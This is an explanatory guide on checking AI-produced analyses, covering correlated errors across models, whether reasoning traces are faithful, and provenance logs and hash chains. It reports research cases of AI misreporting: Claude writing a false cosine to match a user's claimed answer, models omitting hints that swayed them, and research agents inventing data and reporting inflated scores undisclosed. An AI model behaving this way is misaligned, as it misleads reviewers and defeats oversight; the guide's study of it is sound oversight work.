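About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the program rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may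 be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had tried out in an earlier experiment.

The experiment somewhat overstates the danger for a reviewer who compares two outputs. Each test produced 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even if they got different results wrong. Comparing the outputs would have revealed some of the joint failures.

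### Another AI as the second builder

A second AI system can build a shadow model in minutes, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs. It used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial screening. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common shared mistake was again in geometry. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

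Extra versions still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, but majority votes among three failed only 131 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

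When two models fail on the same problem, a reviewer will notice the disagreement if their wrong answers differ, but often the answers are the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set of results, where random choice would have given 33%. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

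An analysis usually ends in a number rather than a choice among four options, so two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to give the same answer. But a shared misreading will produce the same figure to the last decimal. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that taking the most common answer from models by different developers worked better than asking one model repeatedly. However, comparing the models' answers could not have exposed every error, because all the models gave the same wrong answer to up to 4% of the problems on each mathematics test, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions on a broad knowledge test.

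### What agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often both versions make the same error. The table compares two possibilities over 1,000 analyses, assuming each version is wrong 10% of the time. In the first, errors are independent, and when both versions are wrong, their answers match one time in five. In the second, both versions make the same error in 5% of analyses and are never both wrong otherwise.

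| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 | 50 |
| All agreements | 812 | 900 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 0.25% | 5.6% |

When two versions agree, the chance that the result is wrong falls from 10% to about 0.25% if their errors are independent, but only to about 5.6% if they have shared errors. Versions with shared errors also agree more often, so a high rate of agreement is not reassuring by itself.

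Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the chance that both versions are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both error rates are 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. The shared-error column corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

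Gorbett and his co-authors used the formula to study pairs of models judging whether claims were true. With one method of reading the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

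The formula helps explain why changing families achieved so little. If both error rates are 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3% of cases. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 2.0%. A reviewer should therefore not choose a much weaker model as the second builder just because another company made it.

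### Making the second version more independent

A model from another family is still worth using if it is equally good, because it may interpret an unclear request differently. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI models measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 agents running Claude. Someone who used OpenAI models for both versions would probably not have learned that the question was ambiguous. But changing the model won't reveal every alternative. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the relative changes that 58% of the human finance teams preferred, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the use of a trend line.

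The second builder must also work without seeing the first result. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that could reach one another's files copied the outputs. Later in the experiment, the researchers deliberately showed the agents the five top-rated reports. The agents imitated the reports without resolving how volume should be measured. Of those that had measured it in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

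Using a different method can prevent both versions from containing the same slip. For the valuation, the second builder could track a balance over time instead of discounting each inflow. The balance starts at −£8.0m and accrues 8% interest each year before that year's inflow arrives. After five years it is £0.88m, which is worth £0.60m today. The usual method can go wrong by discounting each inflow by one year too few, but this method has no corresponding step. However, if both builders think the money arrives at the start of each year, both methods will give £1.29m.

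Someone else has to interpret the request to catch a misreading of that kind. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications in three different languages, all by the same author, and remark that only the syntax was independent. Another group had two specifications written separately and compared them before programming began, which exposed faults while they were still easy to fix. A reviewer can do the same by writing a specification from the original request, asking a colleague to write another separately, and comparing the two before either person builds anything.

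The second builder should also go back to the original records and prepare them again. If the first analysis used a cleaned file that was missing a month of sales, a second analysis of that file will produce the same wrong total, even with a different model and method.

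## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

When a shadow model and an AI system disagree, the reviewer wants to know how the system reached its figure. Many language models write a reasoning trace, which seems to explain this. They either restate the problem, try approaches and work through calculations for hundreds or thousands of words before they reply, or set out their steps in the reply itself. The trace looks like workings, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

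### What users see

The reviewer may never receive the trace. Anthropic tells developers that they never get Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary, but with many Claude models they have to request it. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models and lets developers opt in to a summary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can show the full text, so researchers who need it mostly study those.

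These rules apply to developers. Someone using a product that another company built on Claude or GPT sees at most what that company passes on. If an assumption is missing from a summary, a reviewer who has only that summary can't tell whether the model never made the assumption or the summary left it out.

### Three questions about a trace

A reviewer should ask three separate questions:

- Is the trace correct? The data, assumptions and arithmetic in it should be right.
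- Is it faithful? A faithful trace reflects what actually produced the answer.
- Is it complete enough to recompute the result? Someone else should be able to start from the stated inputs and reach the same figure without guessing.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a reasoning trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. A model can also write out a sound calculation that played no part in its answer.

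*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses similar distinctions mathematically, using *P* for the request, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer. The trace is sufficient if *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace, is low. It is complete if *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, which means that someone who has read the trace would learn almost nothing more about the answer by also reading the request. A trace that omits a remark in the request that changed the answer is therefore incomplete. The trace is necessary if altering it changes the answer. A reader can judge from the text whether the trace is sufficient, but testing whether it is necessary requires altering it and seeing what the model does. Users of hosted products usually can't do this because they don't have the raw trace.

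An auditor often doesn't need to know whether a trace is faithful. If the trace contains every input and step, the auditor can recalculate the result. If the figures match, the result follows from those inputs whether or not the model used those steps, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author thought of it.

Faithfulness matters when the reviewer can't check a claim by recomputing and has to rely on the text, as with a claim that the model compared three data sources and chose the best. It also matters for judgement calls. A reviewer may be able to reproduce a valuation exactly from its growth rate, even though the model chose that rate only because the user had mentioned the figure they were hoping for.

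### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal steps. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method set out in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components that imitate them, then follows how the concepts active inside the model influence one another. The researchers asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59, without any written steps, and found two calculations running in parallel:

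1. One estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a total somewhere near 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model seems to have memorised, as people memorise addition tables.
3. The model then combined the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

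When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it during training. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models also use an unfamiliar method, representing numbers as points on a kind of spiral and adding by manipulating the spiral.

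Claude's explanation was correct and complete enough for a reader to recompute the answer, but it wasn't faithful, because it described carrying and Claude had reached the answer another way. That did no harm here, since anyone who followed the explanation would also get 95. If the answer had been wrong, a reviewer might have spent a long time looking for a mistake in the carrying.

The addition example is evidence about explanations that users request afterwards, because Claude wrote no steps before answering. Anthropic also looked at problems where Claude wrote out its steps. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the text. But when it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4, Claude worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A reviewer who only checked that 0.8 times 5 is 4 would have found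 nothing wrong, but a calculator gives a cosine of about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees.

Reviewers can't use this method on a forecast. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside the model. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in which they biased a question towards a particular answer and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the bias. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, an AI judge read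 its reasoning to check whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

The traces did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Young also used a second classifier, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and seldom changed the model's choice.

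| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

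Models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that most resemble ordinary business requests, which often mention last year's figure or the number a senior colleague expects. The classifiers' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the word search counted any mention of the professor, while the main judge checked for signs that the answer depended on his opinion. A trace can mention the professor but give other reasons for agreeing with him.

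These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test but only 39% in an earlier study, and Young thinks his more explicit wording is part of the reason. Some models may also have switched answers because they were unsure, not because of the hint, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge.

By a rough word search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of replies did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though they might leave it out only to keep the reply short. Either way, a user who sees only a reply that omits the hint gets no warning. It is safer to keep the expected figure out of the request, or to rerun the analysis without it if somebody has already mentioned it.

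### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written steps of 16 models. The table shows how often this changed the answer for six of those models when they judged whether a film review was positive and when they solved school mathematics problems.

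| Model | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

A model can get a low figure even when it needs its written steps. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the mathematics problems right when it wrote out its steps and 2% when it had to answer directly, so it clearly needed them. But removing any one step rarely mattered, probably because the model could work out the missing step from the rest. A careful calculation that gives every subtotal twice would also get a low figure, because removing one copy leaves the other.

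High figures may be misleading too. Basu and Chakraborty also gave each model a single sentence of its reasoning and asked for the answer again. On the film reviews, o4-mini repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. It probably gave no usable answer in most of these trials. If it also gave no usable answer in trials where sentences were missing, and those trials were counted as changes of answer, the 88.3% is too high. DeepSeek-R1-70B repeated its answer 40% of the time, so the evidence that its steps matter is more convincing, especially in mathematics.

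Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a wrong step into its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Google's Gemma 2 9B carried the mistake into its final answer in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics, 22.3% in general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The comparison is unfair because the mathematics questions had numerical mistakes and the others had verbal ones. However, numerical mistakes in harder arithmetic reached the answer in 64.5% of cases, so difficulty seems to matter more than the kind of mistake.

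A wrong step in a trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, particularly on an easy task, where the model may have ignored or corrected the mistake. Ignoring a mistake can be sensible because the model still has the original question to work from.

Harder tasks don't always make the steps matter more. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models puzzles requiring two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. At the point where a model wrote an intermediate answer, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run with a different intermediate answer, then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the replacement implied. It did for 76.9% of Qwen3-4B's steps. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. Editing the text instead of the internal activity gave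 higher figures for both models, so experiments that only edit text may overstate how faithful traces are.

A model may also settle on its answer long before that answer appears in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on the right answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model was still writing out its deliberations after the estimate had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. A reviewer should therefore give no weight to a sentence like "let me double-check the total" unless the trace contains a check the reviewer can repeat.

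### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A reviewer with a long trace might hope to save time by checking only the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can identify them. They took a model's reasoning on mathematics problems, restarted the model 50 times from each point in the text, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. The importance of a step is

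(share reaching that answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step).

In one trace, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time had no effect, but the second led it to find a sign error, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%, giving that step an importance of 0.42.

Du and colleagues counted a step as important if it changed the share by more than 0.1, which only about 2% of steps did. They then asked other AI models to pick out these steps from the text. The best model without special training scored one-ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. A perfect judge would have scored about 61% and 72%,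 respectively.

The readers were AI models and the traces came from small models, so the experiment does not show how well a person would do with a financial analysis. Importance in this sense also differs from what matters to an auditor. If the model would calculate a subtotal on every run, that step has zero importance, but a mistake in it could still make the result wrong. A reviewer therefore has good reason to recompute every figure that feeds the result, not just those in the steps that look decisive.

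### What traces are good for

Traces still contain information that a bare result does not. When Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed about trading volume, a trace showing whether they had counted dollars or shares would have explained why. A trace may also show that the model read "this year" as the calendar year when the client meant the financial year, or treated a code for missing data as a real income. The reviewer can compare such statements with the request and the data, and redo any arithmetic. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks like these over judging whether the reasoning sounds plausible. They regard imperfect faithfulness as a problem to measure and reduce, not a reason to ignore traces.

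There is also a theoretical reason to expect traces to be more faithful on long calculations. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word or part of a word. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a problem can exceed that limit if its steps depend on one another and its length varies with the input. The model can work around the limit by writing down intermediate results and using them in later steps. If it can't do the task without writing them down, at least part of the trace has to contribute to the answer.

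The experiments partly support this. Du and colleagues found that responses to harder mathematics problems more often contained at least one important step. When they asked a model for moral judgements, 58% of its responses contained such a step, but only 15% did when the request suggested an answer, since the model no longer needed to work one out. But Li and colleagues found that internal and written answers tended to be less closely aligned on the tasks where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem and still give a misleading account of when it reached the answer.

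Reviewers may not always have written reasoning to read. Some experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* expect future models to reason internally instead of in text.

### How to review a trace

It helps to ask for the assumptions, inputs and intermediate figures in the original request, so that the reply contains them even if the product hides the model's reasoning. The reviewer can then work through the text as follows:

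1. Save the text with the result, and note whether it is the full trace, a summary or steps written in the reply.
2. List every assumption, including definitions, dates, units and the treatment of missing data. Compare the list with the request, and ask the client about any choice that the request left open.
3. List every input and check it against its original source.
4. Recalculate the result from the checked inputs in a spreadsheet or script, without copying any subtotals from the trace. Then compare each intermediate figure with the one in the trace.
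5. Mark anything that can't be recomputed or checked as unsupported, including statements that the model looked something up or verified a total.

Suppose the trace behind the earlier £1.29m valuation, where the system discounted every inflow by one year too few, contained the statements below.

| Statement in the trace | What the reviewer does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The project costs £8.0m. | Checks the contract | Correct |
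| Inflows start at £2.0m and grow by 4% a year. | Checks the client's request | Correct |
| At 8%, the inflows are worth £2.000m, £1.926m, £1.855m, £1.786m and £1.720m today. | Recalculates them from the inflows and the rate | Each is 8% too high. The first should be £1.852m. |
| The total is £9.286m. | Adds up the five values | Correct for those values, apart from rounding |
| The discounting follows the standard formula. | Looks for a calculation to repeat | Unsupported |
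| The net present value is £1.286m. | Subtracts the cost from the corrected total of £8.598m | Wrong. It should be £0.598m. |

A reviewer who only checked that the figures in the trace agreed with one another would have approved this valuation, because the total and the subtraction both follow from the five wrong values.

If the recalculation matches, the reviewer should keep it, because it serves as workings for the result. If it doesn't match and the trace contains no obvious mistake, the model may have left out a step or reached its answer another way. The reviewer can then ask the model for the missing step, but should treat the reply as a suggestion to test, however clear or detailed it is. In Grossman and Hsu's test, Claude's reason for altering a data value sounded expert but was dubious.

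## Keeping a log of what the system did

Unlike a reasoning trace, which is the model's own account of its work, a provenance log comes from the software around the model. That software records each event as it happens, such as the request received, the file opened, the query run and the number of rows returned. If a query is in the log, it ran, whatever the model later writes about it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to collect such a log. Developers add a short marker to each function that an AI agent can call, and the software saves the inputs and outputs every time the function runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, together with the model's name, provider and settings. The group designed this for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where an AI agent is meant to choose the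 settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices. One bad decision could spoil many later layers, so the engineers want to be able to trace a fault back to the prompt and data behind it.

### The log behind one sales figure

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such records in *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a figure. An activity, such as a query, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or software, bears some responsibility for an activity. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) applies these terms to AI systems, treating prompts and the arguments of a tool call as entities that an activity used, and responses and results as entities that it generated.

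Suppose a retailer asks an AI system for its sales from July to September, and an analyst reports the total as £4.2m. In W3C's notation, a shortened log could look like this:

```
entity(request, [ex:text="Sales for July to September, by region and in total"])
entity(ledger, [ex:rows=3112, ex:sha256="9f2c..."])
entity(branches, [ex:rows=41, ex:sha256="07be..."])
agent(assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="2026-09-15"])
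agent(analyst, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

activity(model_call, 2026-10-05T09:14:02, 2026-10-05T09:14:09)
used(model_call, request)
wasAssociatedWith(model_call, assistant)

activity(add_region, [ex:sql="SELECT * FROM ledger JOIN branches USING (branch_code)"])
wasInformedBy(add_region, model_call)
used(add_region, ledger)
used(add_region, branches)
entity(regional_sales, [ex:rows=2874])
wasGeneratedBy(regional_sales, add_region)

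activity(add_up, [ex:sql="SELECT SUM(amount) FROM regional_sales"])
wasInformedBy(add_up, model_call)
used(add_up, regional_sales)
entity(total, [ex:value="4213806"])
wasGeneratedBy(total, add_up)

activity(write_report)
used(write_report, total)
wasAssociatedWith(write_report, analyst)
entity(reported_figure, [ex:value="£4.2m"])
wasGeneratedBy(reported_figure, write_report)
```

A reviewer can use the log to trace the £4.2m back to the sales behind it. A query in SQL, a language for working with tables, added up 2,874 sales to get £4,213,806, which the analyst rounded. But the ledger held 3,112 sales. The other 238 disappeared when the system joined the sales to a list of branches to look up each branch's region. This step should not remove any sales, but the type of join it used keeps only the rows whose branch code appears in both tables. The reviewer asks for the missing rows and finds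 £0.36m of sales at a branch that opened in August and isn't on the list yet, so the right total is £4.57m.

The row counts revealed this. It would not have been clear from the code alone, because the query is a normal way to add a region to each sale.

A useful log needs at least the following fields.

| Field | In the example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot and hash | The ledger file, with a hash starting 9f2c | Confirming that the system worked on the same file that the accounts department holds |
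| Request | Sales by region and in total | Finding choices that the request left open, or a hint of the hoped-for answer |
| Model and version | The version of 15 September | Knowing whether two results came from the same model |
| Tool calls with arguments | The two SQL queries | Inspecting the calculation |
| Row counts before and after each operation | 3,112 and 2,874 | Finding lost or duplicated records |
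| Outputs | £4,213,806 | Comparing the calculated figure with the reported one |
| Human edits | Rounding to £4.2m | Finding a wrong transfer, and whom to ask about it |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the code. Nobody can rebuild the file from its hash, so the retailer has to keep the snapshot too.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logs for organisations that build or deploy language models, and these include most of the same fields. The logs would also record the standing instructions that a product adds to each request, the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, and each human approval with its reason. The standing instructions matter for analyses too, because they may tell the model to fill gaps in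 the data or keep its answers short, and the user never sees them.

### Whether logs help reviewers find errors

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems that run experiments and write them up as scientific papers. The task was to learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of symbols. The researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%.

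In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and four of those five runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. A reader who knew the limit could have rejected those four scores without seeing anything else. The other system, Agent Laboratory, used part of the data in one run and invented data in another, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. The scores were 71% and 66% against a limit of 70%, so a reader would have had little or no reason to suspect them. The researchers found the substitutions by reading the code and logs, where the stated reason for inventing data was faster training or prototyping.

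Luo and his co-authors then had a language model judge whether such research contained one of several flaws, such as reporting only the experiments that did well on the test data. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but still wrong in about one case in four.

### RADAR, which checks operations against the log

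A log can also prevent errors if software checks it during the analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that does this. A language model decides what to do, and RADAR carries out and records the operations, though it sometimes refuses one.

RADAR first profiles every available file. For each table or worksheet, it records the columns, some of the values, and whether it read everything or stopped at a limit. When a question arrives, the model identifies the information needed and selects files that seem likely to contain it. RADAR returns the relevant passages and rows with their locations, and reports what it left out.

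The model must then choose from eight types of operation. For example, *Scan* loads a table, *Probe* examines the values in a column, *Query* runs SQL and *Answer* submits the result. Each type has set fields for its arguments, and a query must name the tables it uses and the table it creates. RADAR can therefore look up the information it already has about those tables before running the query.

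Coverage determines what RADAR may conclude from that record. Suppose the model wants the rows where the country is "United States". If *Probe* has listed every value in the column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the query can't match anything, so RADAR rejects it and returns the two values. If RADAR has seen only a preview of the column, "United States" may appear further down, and the query goes ahead. RADAR treats a list *L* of a column's values as complete only if

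0 < *d* ≤ *τ*, and *L* contains exactly *d* values with no repeats,

where *d* is the number of different values in the column, ignoring blanks, and *τ* is the longest list that RADAR will consider.

Another rule covers joins that don't specify how rows should be paired. An earlier agent used one to put two top-five rankings side by side. It combined every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing 25 rows instead of five and no error message. RADAR stops such a join before it runs and prompts the model to specify how the rows correspond or confirm that the join should produce every combination.

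An empty result is suspicious but can be correct, so when a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR adds details of the values involved and lets the model decide. If a query crashes, RADAR may have a language model repair it, but rejects any repair that draws on different data sources. The log keeps both the original query and the repaired one.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs (70%) the result was wrong but looked normal. RADAR made 289 such silent errors on the same tasks.

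| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection of data, as a share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation of data, as a share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |

These shares imply that transformation errors, such as the faulty pairing of the rankings, fell from about 120 to about 38, which accounts for roughly 80 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided. Errors in the form of the output, such as a missing file, fell by nearly half as a share of delivered results. Data selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161 and make up more than half of the remaining errors. This makes sense because a record of the tables can show a missing country name or a join that multiplied the rows, but not which year or which customers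 the client had in mind.

RADAR differs from DS-STAR in many ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to its log. Switching off the checks, feedback and repairs raised silent errors from 289 to 377. Instead withholding the initial evidence drawn from the files, which left the model with only basic file information, raised them to 409. Knowing what the files contained therefore mattered at least as much as the checks.

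The researchers audited their own system and looked for silent errors only among runs that scored zero, so they could have missed some in answers that earned partial credit. RADAR did slightly worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks in one benchmark, at 81% against 86%. But it was cheaper on the benchmark where agents had to find their own sources, costing $1.16 for all 104 tasks, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR.

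### When the model writes the log

In some systems, the model writes the log entries itself, which brings back part of the problem with reasoning traces. For example, ProReviewer, an AI agent that reviews scientific papers, takes notes as it reads, recording the paper's claims, its own questions and other observations. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite at least one of these notes. The software stores where each note came from and rejects citations of notes that don't exist, but the model decides what the notes contain.

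In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) had two experts check 120 strengths and weaknesses from reviews of 30 papers. The cited notes supported the reviewer's point in 98.3% of cases, but only 87.2% of the 172 cited notes matched the paper under review. For 84.2% of the points, the notes both supported the point and matched the paper.

A reader who only compared the reviews with the notes would have found almost nothing wrong. Most of the failures happened earlier, when the model copied a number from the wrong row or column of a table, or added an explanation that the paper did not give. In one case it reported a method's error as 0.5251, a value from the row for a different setting, instead of 0.5336. Most misreadings like this were in tables with several levels of column headings, which are common in company accounts.

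The notes were still useful. In a separate test with planted errors, the model sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the final review, so a person reading the notes could have found it. A reviewer should treat such entries as leads and check each important one against its source. It also helps to know who writes a product's activity log. The "Claude Log" tab in Anthropic's Excel add-in, for example, deserves more trust if the software fills it in than if the model does.

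### What a log leaves out

A complete and accurate log can describe the wrong analysis. If the retailer wanted sales net of returns, every entry in the example could be true and the total still wrong. The log helps here only because it contains the request, which the reviewer can compare with the queries. Ojewale and colleagues add that a log shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

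This matters most when the model writes a number directly, because the software can record the request and the reply but not what happened in between. If the system opens the ledger and the model then types a total without calculating anything, the log will show the ledger as an input and the total as an output, as though the total came from the ledger. W3C warns against this inference with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while working, but the painting does not derive from it. A figure has workings only if the log records an operation whose output is that figure, such as the query that added up the sales, so the reviewer should look for that operation.

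Logs also have gaps. A function that the developers forgot to mark leaves no entry. Souza and colleagues note that their first version stored only an agent's name and identifier, although their design also allows for recording the versions of its tools. People's actions are especially likely to be missing. According to *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), current standards for provenance and for monitoring AI systems record model calls and agent actions, but not what the user does. If someone types over a cell after the system has finished, the last figure in the log may differ from the one reported.

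A reviewer can find some gaps in the log by comparing each entry with the next. The hash of each file an operation produced should match the hash of the file the next operation used, and the last recorded output should match the figure in the report. If one step outputs 3,112 rows and the next reads 3,050, something happened in between that the software did not record.

A log can also be so long that warnings in it go unread. Ojewale and colleagues expect systems in continuous use to produce millions of records. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu runs, built on language models. In one, a component could not find a file and began running without its filters. It logged the change, but nobody read the entry for five days. In another, an error page from a website ended up among the saved data, and the model turned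 it into a confident report about a crisis at an AI company.

About 70% of the failures Wu describes came to light because a person noticed something odd in the output, although the system had more than 4,000 automated tests. This suggests that a log seldom alerts anyone by itself. It doesn't show that tests are useless, because Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed at first. The practical way to read a log is to start from the reported figure and work back through the operations that produced it, then search the rest of the log for error messages, changes in row counts, and human edits.

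### Detecting later changes to the log

Somebody who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log after the event. A hash chain makes this detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, gives each entry a hash calculated from its own contents, its number in the sequence and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entryₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes. If somebody changes the row count in entry 40, its contents no longer match *h*₄₀. Recalculating *h*₄₀ doesn't help, because entry 41 contains the old value. Deleting the entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

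However, someone with full control of the log can recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards and produce a chain with no visible break. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. Another party can detect either change if they hold a copy of the latest hash from before the change, because the altered chain will no longer contain it.

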